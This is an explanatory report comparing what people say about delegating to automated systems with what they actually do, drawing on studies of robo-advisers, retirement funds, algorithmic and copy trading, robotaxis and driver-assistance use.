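Among types of autopay, the automatic minimum payment comes closest to delegating a judgement, because how much debt to repay is a financial decision. The cardholder still picks the formula in advance and the software applies it, but many cardholders then stop revisiting the choice.

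## Do investors who prefer human advisers still hand money to robo-advisers?

Unlike autopay, which sends money to a payee the customer has already chosen, a robo-adviser decides where the money goes, and many keep trading without asking the client again. Few people with a human adviser say they would switch to a robo-adviser. Yet five large US services managed nearly $190 billion by February 2019, according to figures cited in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024). More than half of that was with the fund company Vanguard, whose service also gave clients a person to talk to.

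### From questionnaire to trade

The client answers a questionnaire, often only 10 to 15 questions long, about age, income, goals and willingness to take risks. An algorithm uses the answers to choose a portfolio, usually a mix of cheap funds that each track a whole market.

Most of these algorithms build on a method that the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952. It takes each investment's expected return, how much it fluctuates, and how closely the investments move together, then calculates which mixes have the highest expected return for each level of risk. For example, if two funds each fluctuate by 20% a year and move independently, an equal mix of them fluctuates by about 14%, because their good and bad years partly cancel out.

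After that, the robo-adviser mostly maintains the portfolio. If the target is 60% shares and a rising market pushes that to 70%, it rebalances by selling some shares and buying bonds. Some services also sell funds that have lost value, use the losses to reduce the client's tax bill, and buy similar funds so that the portfolio hardly changes.

A discretionary service makes all these trades on its own. At Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, the algorithm proposed one of five glide paths, schedules for changing the mix of shares and bonds over time. A human adviser explained the plan, and the client accepted it. After that, the software checked the portfolio every quarter and traded if the portfolio had drifted too far from its target. Among the levels of autonomy, this is acting within set limits.

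Other services wait for the client's approval before they trade. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied a tool that an Indian brokerage offered its clients. It worked out a better mix of shares and listed the trades needed to reach it, which the client could place with one click. The median user used it once. Unlike clients of a discretionary service, who delegate every future trade when they sign up, these clients had to return and delegate again each time.

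### What investors say

For a study published in February 2022, Vanguard surveyed more than 1,500 US investors who already had a human adviser or a robo-adviser. Vanguard's *value of human and robo advice* reports that over 90% of those with a human adviser would not switch to a robo-adviser, while 88% of those with a robo-adviser were willing to switch to a human. Vanguard sells both kinds of advice, and it presented the results to human advisers as a chance to win clients from robo-advisers.

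Investors can prefer a human adviser and still be satisfied with an automated one. InvestmentNews' *Do human advisers make clients happier than robos?* (2016) describes a survey of 2,002 investors in which 73% of people with an automated service were satisfied with it, compared with 75% of those with a traditional planner. Only about 7% of the investors used a robo-adviser.

A 2019 YouGov survey of 2,061 adults in Germany allows a more direct comparison of what people say and what they do. Of those surveyed, 29% had heard of investment algorithms of the kind robo-advisers use. Asked to imagine investing €20,000 with either a human fund manager or an algorithm, 48% of that group chose the algorithm, but only 7% actually invested with a robo-adviser. The nominal gap is −41 percentage points, so people here delegated much less than their answers suggested.

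Most of that gap probably comes from the question, which offered only two options. In practice, people can also go to their bank, as 37% of the group did, or pick their own investments. Older investors had also made their arrangements before robo-advisers existed. If nobody outside the group used a robo-adviser, only about 2% of all German adults did, mostly because the other 71% had never heard of the algorithms.

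### How much money do robo-advisers manage?

Wealthfront (2026), one of the largest independent US robo-advisers, reported a record $96.6 billion on its platform at the end of April 2026, up 19% in a year. That total overstates how much investing people have delegated, because it includes cash accounts, whose holders have not asked software to invest their savings. At the end of October 2025, cash accounts held $47.0 billion of the $92.8 billion total, and Wealthfront managed only $45.8 billion as investments.

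Wealthfront had 1.38 million clients at that point, about eight times the 171,000 that D'Acunto and colleagues give for 2017. That is only about 0.5% of US adults, and some of those clients may hold only cash. US defined-contribution plans, the workplace retirement accounts whose value depends on contributions and investment returns, hold more than $14 trillion, according to Vanguard's *How America Saves* (2026). The $45.8 billion is about 0.3% of that.

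Wealthfront managed about 6% of the money at the five large services in early 2019. If it still had that share, the five would now manage about $780 billion, equal to 5% to 6% of the amount in defined-contribution plans. That would be a smaller share of all Americans' investments, since they also have a lot invested outside those plans. This is a rough estimate of the industry's size, and it could be well off if Wealthfront has grown faster or slower than its rivals.

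In 2024 JPMorgan Chase closed its robo-adviser, and Goldman Sachs transferred its digital investing accounts to Betterment, another robo-adviser. These exits suggest that demand was weaker than the banks had hoped, but a bank could also lose money with plenty of willing clients, because small accounts bring in very little revenue. An annual fee of 0.3%, which was Vanguard's top rate, brings in $30 from a $10,000 account.

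### Do people avoid algorithms when their own pay is at stake?

Researchers have tested whether low adoption reflects algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even when an algorithm does better. *Robo-investment aversion* (Niszczota and Kaszás, 2020) reports five online experiments with 3,828 people, in which the results varied with the question asked.

In the first three studies, participants imagined that either a fund manager or an algorithm could decide which industries a pension or mutual fund invested in, and rated how acceptable this was. The algorithm scored lower every time, by 0.3 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. But these ratings are about what an algorithm should be allowed to do, often on moral grounds such as avoiding controversial companies. Someone could object to that and still let an algorithm manage an ordinary index portfolio.

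In the fourth experiment, 705 participants made an actual choice between forecasters. After looking at a year of share prices, they chose either a neural network or 11 people who had done best in an earlier test of investment knowledge to forecast the prices two months ahead. Those who picked the more accurate forecaster got double pay. The network was chosen by 52%, so there was no sign of aversion overall, although fewer chose it for controversial companies (48%) than for others (57%).

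In the fifth experiment, the share choosing the network fell to 43%. This time, participants' pay didn't depend on the forecasts, and Niszczota and Kaszás also told them that the humans and the network were about equally accurate. They think this information explains the fall, since people who had expected the network to be better no longer had a reason to choose it. The design can't separate this explanation from the possibility that people are averse to algorithms only when nothing is at stake.

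In an experiment at the University of Mannheim, 114 participants, mostly students, took a test of financial knowledge and numeracy, and the top scorer in each session became the fund manager. The others chose ten times whether this person or an algorithm would invest for them, and were paid according to the result. When both charged the same fee, 56% started with the algorithm. The share dropped to 44% in the middle rounds but reached 63% by the end, as the algorithm's slightly better results added up. Participants were no quicker to abandon the algorithm after a mistake than to abandon the human.

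Price mattered far more to participants than whether a human or an algorithm did the investing. In the first round, 13% chose the human when the human cost €1 more, and 15% chose the algorithm when the algorithm cost €1 more.

In *Delegation Decisions in Finance* (2022), clients preferred investment algorithms to finance professionals, even those whose pay was aligned with the clients' interests. People who tended to shift blame onto others were more likely to delegate, while those who made better decisions themselves delegated less often.

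Real payments don't always remove the aversion, though. In *Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2022) gave participants a paid task in which they could spread money across investments themselves or leave it to a robo-adviser that always made the choice with the highest expected payment. Even when deciding on behalf of other people, participants used the robo-adviser in only around 40% of cases.

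The task seems to matter at least as much as the stakes. Participants in Mannheim had to let someone else invest for them either way, so choosing the algorithm did not reduce their control. In the experiment by Filiz and colleagues, participants who chose the algorithm gave up a decision they could have made themselves. That experiment is the closer comparison for most AI agents, because they take over something the user would otherwise do personally.

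The Mannheim result may also be too optimistic because nobody could lose money. Even the worst run of investments left enough to cover the fees. *Casting out the devil with beelzebub* (Bizer and Filiz, 2024) found that people become less willing to use an algorithm that outperforms a human expert when the decision carries a risk of loss, as most investing does.

### Who signed up, and what changed?

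At the Indian brokerage, clients who tried the tool were about the same age as those who didn't, and equally likely to be men. But they already followed their investments more closely, and they had more money in their accounts. Over nearly two years they logged in 658 times on average, compared with 433 for other clients, and made 186 trades, compared with 122.

The tool helped some clients more than others. Those who had owned only one or two stocks roughly doubled that number, and their portfolios fluctuated less. Those with more than ten stocks tended to end up with slightly fewer and traded more afterwards, with no improvement in average returns. In the 2019 version, D'Acunto and colleagues report that all groups paid more attention to their accounts after adopting the tool, whereas one would expect people who had delegated the task to pay less.

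To test whether the tool caused these changes, D'Acunto and colleagues looked at days when the brokerage's staff phoned clients to promote it. They compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients who didn't pick up. This is better than comparing users with everyone else, but clients who take a sales call and agree to try the tool may still differ from those who don't answer.

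Vanguard's clients gave up more control. Rossi and Utkus followed more than 55,000 people who had managed their own investments until they joined between 2015 and 2017. The median client had $407,652 with the company. On average, their portfolios changed like this:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth in index funds | 46% | 81% |
| Share of wealth in international funds | 11% | 31% |
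| Shares | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
| Annual fund charges | 0.23% | 0.10% |

The fund charges exclude Vanguard's advice fee of up to 0.30%, which more than cancelled out the saving.

Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive because clients chose to join and may have wanted a change anyway. This matters less for measuring delegation, because these clients still accepted a plan and then let an algorithm they couldn't inspect overhaul their savings. They spent about six fewer hours a year on their investments, and anecdotal evidence suggests they seldom asked an adviser to alter the portfolio.

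All of this happened years ago, and the newest study of such a service uses data from the same period. *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) examines a large US service, apparently the same one, from 2014 to 2018. Software managed every portfolio, and the company assigned clients to whichever human advisers had room for them. This assignment was close to random, so the researchers could isolate the human adviser's effect.

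The adviser made no significant difference to the portfolio or its returns, but did affect whether the client stayed, especially when markets fell. The advisers who were best at keeping clients met them more often in normal times, whereas the less successful ones got in touch more after losses, when it was too late to help. Clients who left the less successful advisers were more likely to say that they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the service's methods.

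Greig and colleagues estimate that clients valued the ongoing benefit of a better adviser as much as an extra 0.3% return every year. Most of the gain came from making the service more pleasant to use, rather than from increasing confidence in its returns. *Algorithm Aversion*, an earlier summary of the research by team member Walther, likewise attributes clients' discomfort mainly to an ongoing dislike of dealing with an algorithm.

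This helps explain why investors who prefer human advisers still hand money to software. Many want a person to explain the plan and reassure them when markets fall, but don't much mind if that person never places a trade. Surveys that make people choose between a human and a robo-adviser leave out the combination of human advice and automated trading, which the largest service offered.

### Savers who never chose to delegate

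Many more people delegate their investments through an employer's retirement plan, usually to a target-date fund, which shifts from shares towards bonds as a chosen retirement year approaches. Someone who expects to retire in about 2055 can buy a single fund and never adjust it. The fund company sets and follows the schedule for this shift, so savers are delegating to a company rather than to a program that assesses each of them individually.

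In 2025, 61% of savers in Vanguard's workplace plans had their whole account in one target-date fund, up from 2% in 2005. That is about 2.8 million of the plans' 4.6 million accounts, or twice the number of Wealthfront's clients. Employers made much of this decision. The share of Vanguard's plans that enrol workers automatically rose from about 10% in 2006 to 61% in 2025. Among plans with a designated default investment for people who don't pick one, 98% use a target-date fund. PLANSPONSOR's *Vanguard Finds Most DC Participants Invest in One Fund* reports that Vanguard's head of research on these plans credits automatic enrolment with the rise in savers holding a single target-date fund.

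Managed accounts, in which a service chooses and adjusts investments for each saver, are more like robo-advisers. Vanguard's plans don't use them as the designated default, so savers generally have to sign up. When employers offered managed accounts, 9% of savers used them, compared with 84% for target-date funds. The default probably explains much of the difference, but managed accounts also tend to cost more and are harder to understand.

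Some savers choose a target-date fund deliberately, but Vanguard doesn't report how many. Their later behaviour doesn't distinguish them from savers who were placed in one by default. Only 1% of people who held a single target-date fund made any trade in 2025, and the rest may have been content with the fund or have forgotten about it. A robo-adviser's client has at least answered a questionnaire and moved some money, which is better evidence of a wish to delegate than holding a fund chosen by an employer.

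## How far do small investors let programs trade for them?

Private investors who use a trading program have usually chosen to do so, unlike savers in a default retirement fund. But they are a small and unusual group, and published figures often mix them with banks and trading firms.

### Who sets the rule, and who can stop it?

Individuals can automate their trades in five main ways:

| Form | Who decides what to trade | Who can stop it |
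|---|---|---|
| Stop-loss or similar standing order | The investor, in advance | The investor, until the order triggers |
| Program the investor writes | The investor, in advance | The investor, the broker or the exchange |
| Bought strategy | The seller, sometimes using a secret rule | The investor, the broker or the exchange |
| Copy trading | Another trader, one trade at a time | The copier |
| Language-model agent | The model, following the investor's instructions | The investor or the broker, by cutting off its access |

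A stop-loss order sells an investment if its price falls to a set level. A program the investor writes can do much more, such as timing purchases, but it still applies the investor's own rules. People who buy a strategy or copy another trader also hand over the judgement.

IOSCO's *Online Imitative Trading Practices* (2025), a report from the international association of securities regulators, describes Israeli platforms that offer both automatic and manual copying. Automatic copying repeats every trade by the person being copied, the "lead trader", in the copier's account. With manual copying, the copier gets a notification and decides whether to make the trade. Automatic copying needs no approval for each trade within set limits, so a count that combines the two overstates how many people let trades happen without seeing them first. Some brokers also offer algorithms, including AI-based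 ones, as lead traders, and copying one is much like buying a strategy.

With a language-model agent, an investor can describe a goal in ordinary words and leave the model to work out the trades. The technical connections exist, and eToro's *Form 20-F*, the annual report of a large copy-trading platform, says that in 2025 the company opened its systems to outside software and launched AI tools for building trading strategies. The report describes eToro's own AI agent, Tori, as a way to find investments and understand markets, which is closer to advice than delegation. Rules on who is responsible for mistakes are not yet settled. Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) reported in November that India's securities regulator, SEBI, was preparing guidelines for AI in financial markets.

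### India's rules for private investors

SEBI already has rules for simpler programs. Its *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) requires brokers to handle complaints and to get the stock exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer. Every order from an algorithm carries an identifying tag, and the exchange can halt the algorithm with a kill switch. If users can't see how a strategy works, its seller must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed report on the strategy, and register it again whenever its logic changes.

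Investors who write their own programs face lighter rules. They need to register a program only if it sends orders faster than a set rate, and they can use a registered program for their spouse, dependent children and dependent parents. The National Stock Exchange (NSE, 2025) requires other strategies to run on the broker's servers, but these "tech-savvy" clients run theirs from their own fixed internet address.

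In return, they must waive the right to use the exchange's complaints process for losses caused by the program's logic, whereas autopay customers can have errors corrected. Business Standard's *Street signs* (November 2026) reported that NSE had warned brokers not to classify ordinary investors as tech-savvy. This suggests that some people who can't program were trading this way, perhaps without understanding the right they had waived.

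### How many individuals use trading programs?

Algorithms made 57% of all trades in NSE's share market in April 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Algos Have Rewritten the Script for Trading in India*. That figure covers every kind of investor. Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump* attributes the growth in algorithmic trading to high-frequency traders, global trading companies and firms that trade with their own money, and puts adoption among private investors in single digits.

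The best count of individuals covers equity derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of a share or an index. Patankar and Rath (2026), in *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, a SEBI study, give these figures for the year to March 2026:

| Type of trader | Number counted | Share using algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign portfolio investors | 432 | 86% |
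| Firms trading with their own money | 693 | 47% |
| Individuals | 8.42 million | 15% |

The 15% is about 1.26 million people, but far fewer may have chosen to use a program. The figure counts anyone with at least one algorithmic trade in the year, including people whose broker's software automatically closed their same-day positions, typically after 3:20 p.m. These clients may have made all their other trades by hand, so their records are weak evidence of whether they wanted to delegate.

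The 15% figure also doesn't measure how SEBI's new rules affected demand. SEBI had planned to introduce them in August 2025, but brokers and software sellers asked for more time. SEBI (2025) then let brokers phase them in, with the rules applying to every broker from 1 April 2026, the day after the study period ended.

Over the two years to March 2026, individuals classed as algorithm users lost ₹517 billion before trading costs, while other individuals lost ₹1.18 trillion. If algorithm users made up 15% of individuals throughout, they lost about 2.5 times as much per person. People who trade more can lose more and are also more likely to make at least one algorithmic trade, so this difference doesn't show that the programs traded badly.

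By contrast, among foreign portfolio investors and firms trading with their own money, those that used algorithms earned 99% of the gross profits. These institutions have faster systems and more capital than a private investor, so their success is weak evidence of what an individual can expect from a bought strategy.

### Copy trading in Europe

European supervisors have had to decide when copy trading counts as portfolio management. IOSCO reports that in Spain, a service needs authorisation to manage portfolios if it copies trades automatically, but not if the client must act before each trade. The Dutch supervisor also distinguishes services that turn a lead trader's signals into orders from those that leave the decision to the investor. Finance Magnates reports that ESMA, the EU markets regulator, has told supervisors what to expect of firms, including checks that copy trading suits the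 client and that lead traders are qualified.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority says many services sold as "copy trading" may really be mirror trading, which is more automated and gives customers less choice over whom or what to follow. It also warns that scams reported as copy trading have often involved someone managing the victims' money outright.

Good counts of investors who copy others' trades are hard to find. eToro, which launched its copying feature in 2010, had 3.81 million funded accounts in 75 countries at the end of 2025. That is the maximum number of accounts that could have been copying others there, but many customers choose their own investments. The company says 92% of users started by buying shares or cryptoassets or by copying someone, but that figure combines all three groups.

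The evidence on whom people copy is better. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) uses public data collected from four platforms in May 2018. On eToro, only about 1.25% of ranked traders had any copiers. Across the four platforms, the most popular 5% of lead traders accounted for 61% to 93% of all copying relationships. One popular trader's bad decision can therefore be copied into many accounts.

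### Does copying make people take more risk?

The same researchers ran a laboratory experiment with 176 students at the University of Heidelberg in 2017. The details here are from their 2018 working paper. The journal *Management Science* published the final version in 2020.

Participants first chose one of four lotteries, each with two equally likely prizes. The safest paid €8 or €7.20, and the riskiest paid €20.80 or €0.80. Only three people chose the riskiest.

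They then picked one of four artificial assets, each with a starting price of 100, and could sell at any point over 40 periods. The safest stayed at 100. The riskiest normally rose by 10% or fell by 3% each period, but had a 4% chance each period of crashing to 50 and staying there. Anyone who planned to hold it to the end faced about an 80% chance of a crash. Participants knew the odds and could run as many simulations as they liked before choosing.

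Afterwards, everyone chose again under one of three conditions:

| Condition | Participants | Chose the riskiest asset |
|---|---|---|
| Same task again | 80 | 32.5% |
| Saw a ranking of the first group's earlier results | 48 | 47.9% |
| Saw the ranking and could copy someone on it | 48 | 64.6% |

The last figure includes people who copied someone who had previously chosen the riskiest asset. Copiers received whatever that person had earned in their second round, without knowing what that person had chosen or when they had sold.

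In the third group, 17 people (35%) copied someone, and 12 of them picked the top earner. Rankings by earnings make risky choices look good, because the people at the top have often taken a big risk and been lucky. Simply seeing the ranking accounted for about half of the increase in risk-taking between the first group and the third.

More cautious people were more likely to copy. Apesteguia and colleagues estimate that choosing a lottery one step safer raised the probability of copying by 33%, although the evidence weakened once they allowed for other differences between participants. They conclude that copy trading leads people to take more risk than suits them. However, preferences in the experiment were not very stable. In the group that repeated the task without any ranking or copying, the share choosing the riskiest asset rose from 15% to 32.5%.

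The top earner then switched to a much safer asset in the second round and did fairly well. Largely because of this, the group that could copy had the highest average earnings. The researchers still count the copiers' choices as too risky, because the copiers couldn't have known the trader would switch. The switch also shows how much control a copier gives up, since a lead trader can change strategy at any time.

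### Losses and switching off

Evidence from real platforms is mixed. In a study of eToro that Apesteguia and colleagues summarise, Liu and colleagues (2014) found that copied trades were more likely to make money than ordinary ones. But successful copied trades earned less than other successful trades, and losing ones typically lost more, so copied trades can succeed more often and still produce a poor overall return.

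Copiers can stop at any time, but stopping closes all their copied positions at the current price, so someone whose copied trades are down 20% has to accept that loss. A low rate of leaving would therefore be weak evidence of satisfaction, as it is with autopay. The experiment doesn't show how readily people take back control, because participants who copied couldn't change their minds. The Indian and eToro figures don't show how often users override or switch off a program either.

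Those figures also show conduct without a matching statement from the same people, so they can't be used to calculate a stated-actual gap.

The Heidelberg experiment comes a little closer, because it included a questionnaire about participants' tendency to follow others. Their answers did not significantly predict who copied. That analysis covered only 47 people, so it could have missed a modest link. The questions were also general, and participants answered them after making their choices.

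### Why early users are a poor guide to everyone else

India has roughly a billion adults, so even 1.26 million algorithm users would be only about 0.1% of them. They also come from an unusual group, individual derivatives traders, who take risks that most people with savings don't. In Patankar and Rath's study, 43% of these traders were under 30, and 88% lost money after costs in the year to March 2026. About 35% of those who traded during the two-year period owned no shares or share funds at the end of it.

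eToro describes its users as "largely tech savvy", and their median age is 37. They log in about four times a day, for around 12 minutes each time. People who like both risk and technology are likely to try a trading program early, so their behaviour helps show who delegates first. Their rate of use can't simply be applied to the rest of the population. eToro puts the share of Europeans who invest as individuals at 7%, and even if all of them copied other traders, that would say nothing direct about the other 93%.

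These early users could be either more or less willing to delegate than the majority, so their behavior doesn't set an upper limit. If most risk-takers with an account and access to the software still trade by hand, more cautious people may be even less likely to delegate. But many active traders may enjoy trading and not want to give it up, while people who find investing tedious could be happier to hand it over. In the Heidelberg experiment, the cautious participants copied more.

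## Do drivers who fear self-driving cars let cars drive?

Trading programs appeal to a small group of enthusiasts, but so many new cars come with driver assistance that its users are much more representative of the general public. Most American drivers say they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, yet most of those whose cars can steer themselves back into the lane leave that function on. Drivers can mean what they say and still use the lane function, because the survey question is about a car that drives itself and the function only assists a driver.

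### Supervised and driverless cars

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (fully self-driving). At Level 1 the car helps with one task, such as adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Level 2 systems combine two tasks, usually cruise control and steering to keep the car centered in its lane. The driver must watch the road and take over whenever the car meets something it can't handle. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is also driver assistance.

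A robotaxi has no driver. eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* explains that Waymo runs its cars at Level 4, meaning they drive themselves but only within areas and conditions the company has defined. The passenger picks the destination and can't take the wheel.

Drivers who switch on lane-centring hand over steering they would otherwise do themselves, but they can take it back in a moment. Robotaxi passengers can't take control, though they wouldn't have been driving in an ordinary taxi either. They choose between a computer and a human driver, much like the choice between an algorithm and a fund manager in the Mannheim experiment. Someone could easily accept lane-centring and refuse a robotaxi, or the reverse.

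### What the AAA surveys measure

The best-known figures come from AAA, the American motoring association, which has been asking US drivers about fully self-driving vehicles since at least 2016:

| Survey | Afraid to ride | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 75% | – |
| Early 2017 | about 75% | 19% |
| Late 2017 | 63% | – |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | – |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% |
| 2023 | 68% | 9% |
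| 2024 | 66% | 9% |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% |

Drivers' fear of self-driving cars has both fallen and risen. In January 2018, *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reported that 20 million more drivers would trust a self-driving car than a year earlier. Most of that improvement had been reversed by May, when Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported that the share who were afraid had risen from 63% to 73%. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona between the two reports, which probably accounts for some of the rise. CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* reported another increase, from 55% to 68%, in the 2023 survey.

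The latest change in fear of self-driving cars is small, from 66% of drivers to 61%, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* reports a sample of 888 adults and a margin of error of 4.4 points, so much of the change could be due to chance.

The long-term decline in fear also hasn't come with a rise in trust. In early 2017, only 4% of drivers were unsure about self-driving cars, according to Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017). By 2025, 26% were. Among drivers who took a side, about 20% trusted self-driving cars in 2017 and 18% in 2025. More people may have become undecided, or AAA may have made "unsure" easier to choose, which would make the early and late figures hard to compare.

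The description of the car matters too. AAA Idaho said the 2025 results were about a vehicle without the traditional pedals and steering wheel. That sounds more alarming than a taxi with an empty driver's seat, though AAA Idaho may have added that detail itself rather than taking it from the survey question.

AAA does not appear to have published a 2026 result, but other surveys from that year suggest that opinion hasn't moved much:

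- In February, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in one, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable.
- In April, JD Power (2026), a consumer research company, surveyed 2,898 vehicle owners for its index of comfort with self-driving vehicles. The index stayed at 39 out of 100, two points above its 2023 level, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Trust of Autonomous Cars Not Automatic* (2026). The share of owners who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%, so understanding the technology better did not make people noticeably keener on it.

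AAA surveys show that people can want help with driving and still fear a driverless car. Augusta Free Press' *American drivers conflicted about self-driving cars* reports that in 2017 most drivers wanted autonomous technology in their next vehicle, but three-quarters were afraid of a fully self-driving car. In 2025, 64% definitely or probably wanted automatic emergency braking, according to eDriving.

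Some people confuse driver-assistance systems with self-driving cars. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22% of Americans in the 2023 survey expected systems with names like Autopilot or Pilot Assist to drive the car without supervision. When these people answer questions about "self-driving" cars, they may partly be thinking of cars already on sale.

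### How many people ride in robotaxis?

Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, and in March 2026 it said it had reached 500,000. Even that many rides require few people, so the growth is consistent with a survey in which only 13% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving car.

California has the best data because the state regulator publishes ride counts. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week. Even if every ride had carried a different Californian, only 0.9% of the state's roughly 39 million residents would have ridden in a given week. If each rider had taken two rides, the share would have been under 0.5%.

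If 13% of California's roughly 30 million adults trust self-driving cars, that is 3.9 million people. Fewer than one in ten of them riding each week could account for every trip, so the riders need not include anyone who is afraid or unsure. Waymo's growth is therefore compatible with the AAA result but can't confirm it, since ride counts don't show what passengers think.

Waymo is still a small part of the market. Uber and Lyft together make about 25 to 27 million trips a month in California, according to Donnelly, so Waymo's September total was about 6% of theirs. Growth in Waymo's rides has also slowed, from about 182% in the year to September 2025 to 50% in the following year.

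Ridership depends on supply as well as willingness. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and Hubbard notes that the summer dip in rides coincided with this. But 47.9% of the miles its cars drove in California that quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before. This may be because the fleet has grown faster than demand or because Waymo has been moving cars to prepare for new areas, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

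Passengers no longer supervise the car, but they don't hand the whole job to a machine, because Waymo still supervises it. The company's remote staff stepped in to help a stopped car about four times for every 100 rides.

Riders are harder to count than rides, and survey estimates differ. In Pew's survey, 5% of adults said they had ridden in a driverless car. Batur and Pendyala report 7% in *America meets the self-driving car*, from a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. The polling company Gallup found about 10%, according to Gizmodo.

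The highest of these figures, 10% of US adults, is implausible because it amounts to about 27 million people. If its ridership grew at a steady rate, Waymo gave fewer than 20 million rides between May 2024 and March 2026, and many of those went to repeat customers. Rides with other companies and before 2024 would not make up the difference. Some of Gallup's respondents were probably thinking of something else, perhaps a friend's Tesla with FSD switched on. Even Pew's 5%, about 13 million people, looks high given the number of rides.

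People also express more willingness to try a robotaxi than trust in self-driving vehicles, and a single short trip is a smaller commitment than general trust. Marist Poll's *Majority of Americans Not Likely to Ride in Self-Driving Taxi* (2025), a July 2025 survey of 1,542 adults, found that 56% said they were unlikely to try a service such as Waymo if it were available. Up to 44% might try one, more than three times the share who told AAA they would trust a self-driving vehicle.

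MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of Los Angeles County residents in a University of Southern California survey had recently used an autonomous ride service. The survey covered 1,280 residents between February and May 2026. If Angelenos were as open to the idea as the 44% in Marist's national sample, the stated-actual gap would be about −39 percentage points. The comparison is rough because Waymo covered only part of the county, many residents rarely take taxis of any kind, and Marist's question set no deadline.

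### Who leaves driver assistance on?

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, checked whether driver assistance systems were switched on in nearly 2,400 vehicles being serviced at dealerships around Washington, DC. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that 87% had a lane departure system switched on, compared with 51% in a similar study eight years earlier.

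This includes cars set only to warn the driver. Nearly all the cars also had a function that adjusts the steering, and it was on in 76% of those that did. It does much less than lane-centring, since it makes a small steering correction only when the car nears the edge of its lane.

The 2024 figures come from *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2025), which covers only systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts. This makes the result more informative, because a driver who turned the system off once would have found it off on every later trip.

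Many drivers who are afraid of self-driving cars probably let their own car steer a little. In 2023, 68% of US drivers were afraid of self-driving cars, and 76% of the cars checked that year had steering corrections on. If the owners of the checked cars were as fearful as drivers in general, at least 44% of them were afraid and also used the function, because 68% and 76% add up to 44 points more than 100%. The overlap could be smaller if people with newer cars are less fearful.

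Some of this use seems to come from inertia, as with the default retirement funds, rather than deliberate choice. Systems that drivers control through a settings menu were more likely to be on than those with a button, and menus became much more common between the two studies. But drivers had the systems on substantially less often in cars from the two makers that still used sounds and visual warnings for lane departures, where others mostly offered vibrations. Some drivers evidently do take the trouble to switch off warnings that annoy them.

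Paying for FSD is a clearer sign of wanting to delegate. Tesla reports that active subscriptions rose from 0.95 million to 1.48 million in the year to the second quarter of 2026. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”* (Su, 2026), a Chinese-language report for Tencent News, puts them at 1.74 million in the third quarter. That is about 17% of the roughly 10 million cars Tesla has delivered. The share among owners who could subscribe is higher, because some of those cars are no longer on the road and others are in countries that haven't approved FSD.

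More than 75% of Tesla's new deliveries in North America that quarter included a subscription, nearly 20 percentage points more than in the previous quarter. A change in how Tesla prices or packages FSD seems a likelier explanation than a change in opinion, which rarely happens so fast. Tesla also counts subscriptions by the definition in its chief executive's 2025 pay award, which gives it a reason to count generously. A subscription doesn't show how often the owner uses the system.

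Even if every subscriber lived in the US, they would make up less than 1% of the country's roughly 240 million licensed drivers. As with Waymo, the number is growing quickly, but the users could still all come from the minority who already trust the technology.

### Do drivers keep supervising?

Drivers still need to pay attention when they use driver assistance. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which adds lane-centring. Instruments recorded when each system was on, where the drivers' hands were, and whether they were using a phone or other electronics.

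At first, the drivers were about as attentive with Volvo's Pilot Assist as without it. After a month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are the corrected results in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). The original figures were "more than twice" and "more than 12 times", but the researchers found errors in their video coding and recoded all the Volvo footage. They also dropped ten drivers of another car from the analysis.

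A 17-fold rise could mean going from 1 minute in every 1,000 to 17, or from 3 minutes in every 100 to 51, which would be far more dangerous. The effect also seems to depend on the car taking over steering as well as speed. With cruise control alone, drivers in the Volvo were no more distracted than when they controlled both themselves.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), a later study of 29 drivers, shows that the change isn't always gradual. It used the same method with three groups. Two became more distracted in the second half of the four weeks. The third was often distracted or hands-free with Pilot Assist from the beginning, perhaps because those drivers spent more time on roads where it works well.

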